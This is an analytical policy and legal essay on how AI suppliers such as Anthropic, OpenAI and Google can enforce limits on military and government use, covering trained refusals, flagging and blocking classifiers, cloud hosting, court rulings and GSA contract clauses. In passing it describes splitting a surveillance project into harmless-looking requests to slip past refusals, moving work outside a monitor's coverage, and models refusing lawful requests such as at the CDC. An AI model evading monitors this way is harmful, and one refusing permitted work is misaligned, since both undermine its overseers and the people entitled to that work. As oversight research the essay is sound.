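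Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work even on a sealed network with no supplier staff present. The user sees the refusal, but the supplier learns of it only if someone complains or sends back records. Neither side can turn these refusals off with a setting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model as it would ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. A customer with a copy of the model's parameters might be able to retrain it to refuse less, but most customers have to settle what the model will refuse before it is delivered.

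The department tried to do that with its request to OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant a model that no longer refuses routine military questions, since a targeting staff could do little with the consumer version. The phrase covers both meanings, so a supplier has good reason to reject it.

Refusals work better for some prohibitions than for others. A model can recognise a request for a nerve agent, but a table of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to Americans or foreigners. An analyst can divide a large project into small, harmless-looking requests. Refusals can also stop legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found. Since September they have carried a legal risk too, because the appeals court in Washington held that training restrictions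 into a model can count as "manipulating" it under the supply chain law (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

### Classifiers that flag and classifiers that block

Classifiers score a model's prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use. A flagging classifier records the score or alerts someone but lets the exchange continue, while a blocking classifier stops it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

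Users notice when the classifier blocks something but may never know when it flags something, because only those who receive the records can see the flags. The classifier is separate from the model, so the organisation that runs it can tighten, loosen or remove it without retraining the model. Whoever controls the servers therefore usually controls the classifier too.

A classifier that reads one prompt at a time will have a hard time catching mass surveillance, because the scale shows only across many queries. A classifier that counted queries across many users and weeks would do better, but its operator would have to keep detailed records of classified work. A strict classifier would also block some lawful intelligence analysis, and a lenient one would miss some of what the supplier wants to prevent.

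Claude Gov's only monitor flags risky prompts but cannot affect what Claude does next. Suppose an analyst loads the broker's location records and asks the model which Americans meet each other. The monitor might record the prompt with a high risk score. Anthropic cannot read the prompt or the score, so it does not learn that anyone has broken its ban, and no published term requires anyone to tell it. The scores presumably stay with the department or the company that runs the platform. An official there who read them could stop the analyst, and an inspector could later use them to reconstruct what happened.

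Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial model's protections, so its training might still lead it to refuse a request, but Anthropic did not count such refusals as a way to enforce its policy.

The department said it feared that Anthropic had too much control. In the memo supporting the supply chain risk designation, Michael warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had any way to do this. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

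### Cloud-only hosting

OpenAI proposed to retain more control by keeping the model on servers that users reach over a network. It says its agreement is cloud-only and that it runs the safety stack itself, which allows it to update classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

A company that administers the servers can see how much customers use the model, see whatever its classifiers record, and cut off the service. The department can stop using the service, but it cannot remove a filter from machines it does not administer. On a classified network, however, the machines are behind the government's own security, only cleared people may work on them, and a separate cloud provider may own them. OpenAI's statement does not explain how the parties divide administrative control, so its claim to independent verification is hard to assess.

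OpenAI also presents cloud hosting as a barrier to fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device itself. That is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but a model in a data centre could direct other weapons for as long as the connection held. The appeals court described a possible deployment in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the criteria for attack are met and launches a strike, all of which a cloud-hosted model could do. OpenAI would need its other safeguards to prevent such uses.

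It does even less to prevent surveillance. Sorting millions of location records is the kind of work people do in data centres anyway, so only the classifiers, or someone watching the work, could stop it.

### Company engineers on site

OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government use its models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It says these researchers will "help improve systems over time", a milder role than the phrase "in the loop" usually implies in debates about weapons, where a person must act before the system can proceed. Under the contract amendment that The Intercept obtained, the engineers help government employees set up and use the system.

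No public information shows that these employees have the power to stop a use. According to Tillipman, Altman told staff at a company meeting in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the department would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

An engineer may still notice things a classifier would miss, such as an officer asking for help connecting the model to a database of Americans' phone records. But engineers see only the work the department brings them, and the department can send them away because it controls access to its sites and secret programmes. An engineer who saw a breach could discuss it with colleagues cleared for the same work, but could not give the details to managers who lacked clearance.

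Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies how big data and machine learning affect war, told The Intercept that this closeness casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the department. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with it to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Someone whose job is to make a system useful to a military command is badly placed to police that command. Without such people, though, the company might have nobody who sees how the system is used.

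### Control of the filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models with "guardrails off". It says other laboratories weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this comparison, but the California court's findings support it for Claude Gov, where Anthropic could enforce its two prohibitions only through the contract.

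The evidence that OpenAI controls the safeguards itself is thin. The contract extracts it published cover what the department may do with the system, but not who controls the classifiers, where the model runs or what the engineers may see. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier statements. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department has accepted OpenAI's discretion as a contractual right or OpenAI was describing a technical arrangement that the department could later ask it to change.

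Google reportedly made the opposite promise. According to The Decoder, which relied on The Information's reporting, Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. It is unclear from the report whether Google may decline a request. If it may not, the filters enforce the department's rules even when Google disagrees with them. Such filters could still limit misuse by junior staff, who would have to persuade someone senior to request a change, and Google would learn of the request. But they would not stop a use that the department's leaders wanted.

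Anthropic thus had the firmest contractual language but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI accepted softer language and, by its own account, kept the strongest controls. Google's reported terms are weak in both language and controls. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman suggests that OpenAI's control of its cloud and safety systems may constrain the government more than the express limits Anthropic sought, and she is right if OpenAI has described its position accurately.

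This makes the department's choice of supplier look odd. A company that hosts the model and runs blocking classifiers can interrupt an operation much more easily than one that has handed the model over. Tillipman writes elsewhere that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable the model mid-operation, but technically the structure seems to increase that risk. Her other explanation, that OpenAI's terms leave the government to interpret the limits, is more convincing. The department may have cared more about who decided what the contract meant than about who could shut off the model.

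### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's two promises can conflict. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI has full discretion over a stack that may block some of those uses. Tillipman asks which provision would control if that happened, and the published text does not include an answer.

Suppose the department wants to search purchased phone records for a suspected foreign agent, and a classifier blocks the search because most of the phones belong to Americans. The department could argue that it paid for a system it could use for every lawful purpose, so blocking one is a failure to deliver. Hegseth's January memo supports this argument as evidence of what the department wanted. It demands models free of usage policy constraints, which Tillipman reads as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. But the memo instructs the department's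 staff, and it binds OpenAI only as far as the contract repeats it.

OpenAI could reply that the clause permits use of the system for any lawful purpose but does not promise that the system will carry out every lawful task. The same sentence of the contract requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could say that its stack is one of them. Its argument would be stronger if the unpublished text explicitly gives it discretion over the stack, because courts usually prefer a specific term to a general one. On the published words alone, the argument is respectable but might not succeed.

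Statements from both sides make their intentions harder to read. Altman announced that OpenAI would build technical safeguards to make its models "behave as they should, which the DoW also wanted", according to NDTV Profit's *Pentagon Taps OpenAI After Kicking Off Anthropic From US Defence Systems* (2026). That suggests the department agreed to have safeguards but leaves open how the models should behave. The request for minimal refusals suggests that the department wanted different behavior than OpenAI did.

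The party that runs the filter has the advantage at first, because the block stays in place while the lawyers argue, but the department can take its work to another supplier. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. By May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so OpenAI could lose the work over an annoying filter without any ruling on the contract.

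Google's reported promise largely avoids the conflict, since the government can ask Google to change a filter. Claude Gov's monitor avoids it because it never blocks anything.

### What suppliers can see on classified networks

On the day Google signed its agreement, more than 600 of its employees, many of them from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sent an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They argued that secrecy would prevent even Google's representatives from knowing how the military used the company's models. They wrote that the only way to guarantee that Google did not become associated with serious harm was to "reject any classified workloads".

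Anthropic's experience supports their premise. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that U.S. Central Command had used the company's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei could not say whether the models had played a part in the strike that killed the schoolchildren. A supplier in that position cannot enforce a ban or honestly assure the public that the customer has obeyed it.

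The employees' conclusion is less certain, because a company can employ staff with security clearances who are allowed to read a monitor's results. OpenAI says it has arranged something like this. A contract could also require the department to report how many requests a classifier had flagged in each category, without revealing their contents. A sudden rise would not prove a breach, but it would give the supplier a reason to ask questions. The published terms do not require such reports. Even if they did, the supplier would see only the systems its monitor covered, and a customer determined to hide a use could move it to a system outside that coverage.

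### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are a rare public example of a supplier finding a suspected breach and then cutting off a military customer. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), updated nine days later, confirmed that the company's standard terms prohibited such use. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from an independent consultancy.

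The customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli cyber warfare and intelligence unit. Calcalist reported that "a million calls an hour" had become the unit's unofficial slogan for the project. According to SC Media, the Associated Press had also reported that the defence ministry used Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems linked to airstrikes.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. SC Media wrote that the review had confirmed mass surveillance, which went further than Smith's statement.

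The investigators had no direct access to the unit's data and worked from Microsoft's financial statements, contracts, internal correspondence and other company records. A cloud host can therefore know how much storage a customer has bought, where it is and which services the customer uses, without knowing that the files are recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms already forbade this use and it had the technical ability to disable the services, but it acted only after journalists had alerted it to the use.

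Anthropic would have needed the same kind of tip about Claude Gov and could not have disabled the model afterwards. OpenAI could cut off its service if, as it says, it controls its servers, but it might also need a leak to learn of a breach that its classifiers and engineers missed. Leaks are less likely from a classified American network because an employee who talks to a reporter may face prosecution.

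Disabling the services may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

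## What each side can do when they disagree about a clause

Microsoft could disable services because it ran the servers. A supplier without that control has to rely on the remedies in its contract, which depend on whether it signed a standard procurement contract or an other transaction agreement.

### A breach discovered in month six

Suppose a company supplies a model to the department under a two-year contract that flatly prohibits mass surveillance of Americans. In month six, one of the company's security-cleared engineers learns that an intelligence office has been using the model since month two to work out which Americans meet each other from purchased phone-location records.

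Under a standard contract, the company would first write to the contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government. The officer might agree with the company and ask the office doing the work to stop. But the officer does not command that office, and the department's lawyers may deny that the work counts as surveillance.

The company cannot withdraw the model during the dispute, because the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is over. This rule is sensible because a shipbuilder could otherwise pressure the Navy by stopping work over any disagreement. Here, though, it means the company must keep supplying the model for surveillance it objects to.

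In its basic form, the duty covers only claims "arising under" the contract, roughly those that another clause provides a way to settle. If the surveillance ban comes with no remedy, the company could argue that its claim falls outside the duty and that a serious breach entitles it to stop work. This would be risky, because agencies can use a broader version of the clause, and a company that stops work and later loses the argument has itself broken the contract. The department could then terminate for default and charge the company for the extra cost of a replacement. The GSA's standard terms for commercial software are stricter. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must keep performing while it pursues a claim, and may not suspend the agency's rights unless the contract allows it.

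The Contract Disputes Act sets the procedure for that claim. The company submits it in writing to the contracting officer it has been arguing with, who works for the agency and has 60 days to decide a large claim or set a date for doing so. If the officer denies the claim, the company can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. A company that files in month seven might get its first decision around month nine, and an appeal could easily outlast the contract.

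If the company wins, the remedy is mostly money. A board or the court can sometimes declare what a disputed term means, which would help if the declaration came early enough, but neither can order the department to stop using the model. The company would struggle to get such an order elsewhere, because district courts generally refuse to hear suits against the government that are really about a contract. A loss would also be hard to prove, because the department paid the agreed price and the breach mainly harmed the people in the location records, who are not parties to the contract. Courts rarely compensate a contractor for business it lost with other customers, so the company might recover little more than a fee for the extra use.

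Secrecy could prevent a court from resolving the dispute. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), contractors on a cancelled stealth aircraft blamed the government for withholding technical knowledge, but the courts could not test this defence without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood on the day they sued. A company challenging a secret surveillance programme might get the same result.

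A company that sells through an integrator, as Anthropic did with Maven, is in an even weaker position. Because it has no contract with the government, it cannot bring its own claim under the Act. It has to persuade the integrator to bring one, or pursue the integrator under their private agreement, and the integrator may not want to fight an important customer over another company's principles.

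### The same breach under an other transaction agreement

The standard disputes clause, which requires a company to keep performing during a dispute, does not apply to an other transaction agreement unless the parties adopt it. What happens in a dispute therefore depends on the terms the company negotiated before the agreement began.

The two sides may have agreed that their project teams will try to settle the matter and, if they can't, refer it to a senior department official, whose decision is final. The company might have an answer by month eight, but it would come from someone who reports to the same secretary as the intelligence office. If the company has also given up its chance to go to court, it would be worse off than under a standard contract, where an independent judge can eventually interpret the clause.

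With better lawyers, the company might have obtained a right to suspend, on 48 hours' notice, any use it reasonably believes the contract forbids, and to settle the dispute afterwards. The surveillance could then stop within a week, and the department would have to bring the case if it wanted the service back. This is about the most protection a contract can give a supplier. It requires a supplier that can actually suspend the model, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov, and a customer willing to sign a term very similar to the veto Hegseth has ruled out. None of the published terms from 2026 includes this right to suspend.

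Even this clause would not apply until four months after the surveillance began. The office would already have its map of who meets whom, and could keep using it without the model. The contract could require the department to delete anything it produced through a breach, but someone would have to check that it had done so.

### Ending the contract

The department can get out more easily because standard contracts let the government terminate for convenience, which means it can end the work whenever that is in its interest, even if the contractor did nothing wrong. The government pays for completed work and reasonable winding-up costs, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. A contractor can challenge the termination if officials acted in bad faith, but that is very hard to prove. Other transaction agreements usually give the government a similar right. When the company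 complains in month six, the department could therefore end the contract and take its location records to another supplier.

Suppliers do not normally get the same freedom. OpenAI has said that, as with any contract, it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. That may be true if OpenAI negotiated a termination right, but its published extracts do not include one, and the duty to keep performing under a standard contract would make termination risky. In its negotiations, Anthropic tried to make it easy for the department to leave. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the department's systems if the department wanted a different vendor.

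The department could have accepted that offer. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Hegseth threatened to use two such powers anyway.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of others. Hegseth had threatened to use it to obtain Claude without the two restrictions.

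He never tried it, so no court has ruled on whether the Act allows it. The Act's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The department could have replied that a rule about what a customer does with a product is not a term of sale. It would have had more trouble demanding a differently trained version of Claude, because Anthropic did not sell one.

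The threat later hurt the government in court. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, yet days later the government called the company a danger to national security.

### The two designation laws

A supply chain risk designation can apply to subcontracts as well as contracts, and it works much faster than anything the supplier can do. Anthropic's designation took effect immediately. The day after the company received its letters, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

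Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to Lawfare. The section defines the risk it covers as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Just Security, another legal publication, describes the section as a tailored authority for protecting the most sensitive military systems, and argues that officials should not use it to settle an ideological dispute over contract terms.

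FASCSA, which Congress passed in 2018, has a broader definition. According to the text quoted in the appeals court's opinion, the risk may come from "any person". The listed acts are sabotage, adding malicious functions and extracting data, followed by the catch-all "or otherwise manipulate". The act must be one that could "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works.

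Under both laws the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. FASCSA also requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies acting first. Only the appeals court in Washington can review an exclusion under FASCSA, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits.

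Suppliers that challenge a designation also get any remedy late. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that lost revenue counted because Anthropic could not recover damages for it from the government even if the company later won. But the judges gave more weight to the department's choice of AI suppliers during a war. A supplier challenging a designation can therefore get an order stopping it but no money, whereas a contract claim usually brings only money.

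### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin was reviewing Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's announcement on social media and the section 3252 designation. In the announcement, Hegseth barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence.

She held that all this was unlawful retaliation for speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. Much of the evidence of motive came from Hegseth and Trump themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo supporting the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner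 through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. It argued that the refusal itself created the risk. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government had also told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed that danger.

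Lin also declined to apply the more forgiving test that courts have traditionally used when the government acts as an employer or a customer, such as when it terminates a contract or refuses to award one. She saw the measures against Anthropic as an exercise of sovereign power.

On section 3252, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition, which she read to require an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. The government conceded procedural errors, and she found that they mattered. Nothing in the record explained what less intrusive measures the department had considered. The entire rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

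Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the government's continued work with Anthropic made that claim harder to believe. In April, agencies including the National Security Agency reportedly began using the company's new model, Mythos. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against individual agencies.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the department

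Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the decision of 25 September (192 F.4th 537), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. His argument depends on how he interprets the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which shapes the model's design and limits what it does for the customer. The majority considered this manipulation because the word, in its ordinary sense, can mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something. In Katsas's view, manipulation does not require a bad motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions" and as calling its manipulation of Claude a "certainty" rather than a risk.

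This seems to conflict with the finding in California that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits on Claude Gov, but the judges were considering different points in time. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but the company would train the next model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when the department expected it to.

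The government's best argument is that an officer who depends on a targeting system cannot wait to find out whether it will refuse, and that nobody can read a model's training the way an engineer reads a blueprint. But the department tests every new Claude model before using it, and Lin noted that the record did not explain why those tests would miss the problem.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin considered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and saw an agency using the ordinary commercial product, with nothing in the record to suggest it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, and thought the dispute left the department unsure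 whether Claude would perform. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin stressed that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the department had an obvious, less intrusive option, which was to stop buying from the company. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the department had to act quickly. The majority sided with Swingle. According to the National Law Review's summary of the opinion, Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just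 as much. Katsas also noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

The argument about speed is weak because Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, which is a long time to keep a product that poses an urgent danger. Removing software from military systems takes time, but the department could have used some of that time to hear Anthropic's side first. The majority held that a hearing afterwards was enough and that any procedural failings were harmless, because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. After the later hearing, the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court decided both petitions together.

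On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy, which officials had tolerated for years. Katsas could reconcile his reading of FASCSA with Lin's ruling by pointing to the narrower wording of section 3252, and he accepted that she had reasonably found no bad motive by Anthropic. He had no such explanation for their disagreement about the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal explains why the department no longer wanted Claude, but not why Hegseth went so much further than ending the contract. On that point, the evidence Lin gathered is more convincing.

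### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. At the hearing, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she wrote that FASCSA does not apply to this case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reports in its case summary that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk.

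She applied the familiar rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. "Or otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation. A company that openly tells its customer what its product will refuse to do does not deceive anyone. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor who enforces a limit the secretary dislikes must agree to his demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

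The majority has a good textual reply, which is that Congress broadened the definition when it wrote FASCSA, replacing "adversary" with "any person" and "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". But "any person" only settles who can create the risk, and Henderson's point is about what that person has to do. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice about how a product works, it also covers introducing an unwanted function with good intentions, and Congress had no reason to write "maliciously". Her reading gives "maliciously" a meaning of its own and avoids a definition broad enough to cover most of the software industry. The National Law Review's examples of what such a definition would cover are a subscription service that can cut off a customer for not paying and a developer that can send out updates.

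### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic based much of its 13 October petition on the dissent. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists the petition's four complaints: that the majority misread the statute, that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

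A week later, outside groups filed in support. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, names former CIA director Leon Panetta among the supporters. The administration answered on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court to settle. That is hard to accept because the panel interpreted, over a dissent, a statute that applies to every federal agency's technology suppliers.

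The full court has not yet decided whether to rehear the case. If it agrees, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the department's exclusion of Anthropic would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. Her permanent injunction remains in place.

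### What an enforceable limit now costs a supplier

Under these rulings, a supplier can complain about a breach but cannot prevent one if its limit exists only in the contract. If it builds the limit into the model, it can prevent some breaches, but the majority's reasoning then allows the department to treat the limit as a supply chain risk.

The same reasoning could apply to other companies. OpenAI says it runs classifiers that can block a request from the department, and a block fits the words "deny" and "disrupt" at least as well as a trained refusal does. OpenAI is safe from exclusion for now because the department wants its products. The secretary would still have to make the written findings before excluding a company, but the appeals court accepted a brief explanation for them in Anthropic's case.

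A careful supplier might ask the department to list the expected refusals in the product specification. If the model then refused one of those tasks, the supplier could say that the model was working as the department had ordered. The list would also make it harder for the secretary to claim surprise. It might not be enough, because the majority cared about what a supplier does to its product, not how openly the supplier does it. The department's own contractors had accepted the policy that contained Anthropic's restrictions, and that did not protect the company.

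Lin's ruling protects a supplier's right to explain its limits in public. The government may not punish it for doing so by ordering defence contractors to cut all commercial ties with it. On paper, this confines the damage to government work. But the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, because the secretary can choose which law to use. After September, he has strong reason to choose FASCSA and the court that has already approved his reading of it.

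The exclusion may also spread further than the law requires. Contractors must not use Claude to perform a covered federal contract, but it is unclear whether this covers indirect support, such as an accounting tool. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products entirely because of this uncertainty. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it half to all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

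Anthropic has survived, partly because it has many other customers. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes caution among contractors alongside a surge in public use of Claude. A small company that sells mainly to the department would not have other customers to fall back on, and its lawyers would probably advise it to give up the clause.

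## Clauses the government writes to oversee its suppliers

Agencies also write oversight clauses, and most of the standard ones cover the supplier and its product, including where a model came from, what the company does with government data and whether the model's answers are accurate. Few cover what officials do with the model. The clearest example of this focus on the supplier is GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause in the General Services Administration (GSA) supplement to the FAR. The GSA issued three versions of it between March and September 2026. The clause applies to purchases through the GSA, mostly by civilian agencies, and does not govern the Department of Defense's direct agreements with companies such as OpenAI.

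### The March draft and its critics

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, trace the first draft of the clause to an update of the GSA's schedule contracts on 6 March. Under that draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), the contractor grants the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The draft also bars the system from refusing a request "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". The GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

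Suppose an immigration agency wanted a model to use purchased phone-location records to work out who meets whom, and the supplier's usage policy forbade mass surveillance. The draft licence would have allowed the project if it was lawful. Because the clause overrode any conflicting commercial agreement, the usage policy would have had no force. The supplier would also have had to turn off any classifier that blocked the work on policy grounds, but it could have left in place a refusal that came from the model's training. The GSA was therefore willing to allow the kind of restriction that the appeals court in Washington later accepted as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

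An agency and a supplier could have agreed to change the licence and the refusal ban in an individual order. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) expected most agencies to accept the standard terms instead.

She also thought the refusal ban conflicted with the rest of the draft. ChatGPT once refused to tell her whether a needle or a device was better for piercing her daughter's ears, probably because a filter flagged a health question about a child. Suppliers install many such filters because they do not trust the model's answers on medicine or law. Under the draft, keeping the filter might have broken the ban on refusals, and removing it might have broken the separate duty to provide truthful answers. The GSA did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a wrong answer that the filter would have stopped.

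The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the licence itself. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) describes a benefits agency that profiles disability applicants to find those most likely to abandon an appeal. ARI's claim that no current law prohibits this is doubtful, because the statutes that create benefits also determine who is entitled to them, and an agency that rejected valid claims for other reasons could lose in court. ARI's surveillance example is stronger. Amodei's point was about combining purchased records, and ARI extends it to public social media posts, which law enforcement agencies may already read without a court order.

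ARI also argued that a lawful-use term depends on courts to correct the government's legal mistakes, and that courts have had time to do so partly because bureaucracies are slow. An agency that can review a million benefit files in a week may stop payments before a judge hears the first case.

The GSA had reason to set a strong default, because officials who buy a general-purpose tool need to know that it will do lawful work. Tillipman thinks the best defence of the draft is that most agencies lack the technical and contractual skill to negotiate their own protections. She would build up that skill instead of relying on one clause that tries to do too much.

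Small suppliers objected instead that the draft made the contractor answerable for every company behind its product. A firm selling a document-analysis tool built on Claude would have had to ensure that Anthropic complied, although it had little influence over Anthropic. If the firm wrongly told the government that everyone had complied, it could have faced a suit under the False Claims Act, which provides for triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf.

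### What the final clause keeps and drops

On 17 June, the GSA published a second draft that covered only large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The draft received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections. The GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

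The GSA did so through a class deviation, which departs from the published regulation across a whole category of contracts. The deviation stays in force until the GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), the GSA's senior procurement executive, approved rules in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that allow contracting officers to add such a change to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means that the supplier must get something in return.

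The broad lawful-use licence does not seem to have survived. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the GSA pulled back from it in June. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, welcomed a "narrower license grant" in the June draft (PSC, 2026). Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) highlights September changes to the clause's scope, contractors' intellectual property and the rules on bias, none of which would bring the licence back. The GSA probably dropped the refusal ban as well, though this is less clear. Tillipman wrote in August that the June draft had corrected much of the earlier overreach, and the ban was a plain example of what she had criticised.

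If both terms are gone, suppliers' usage policies matter again. The final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms, but only where the two conflict. A policy against mass surveillance would not conflict with a clause that did not address permitted uses, so it could bind the immigration agency unless the agency negotiated it away. The supplier would need to have the policy in place before the award, because under the GSA's standard terms it cannot later narrow the government's rights by rewriting the policy.

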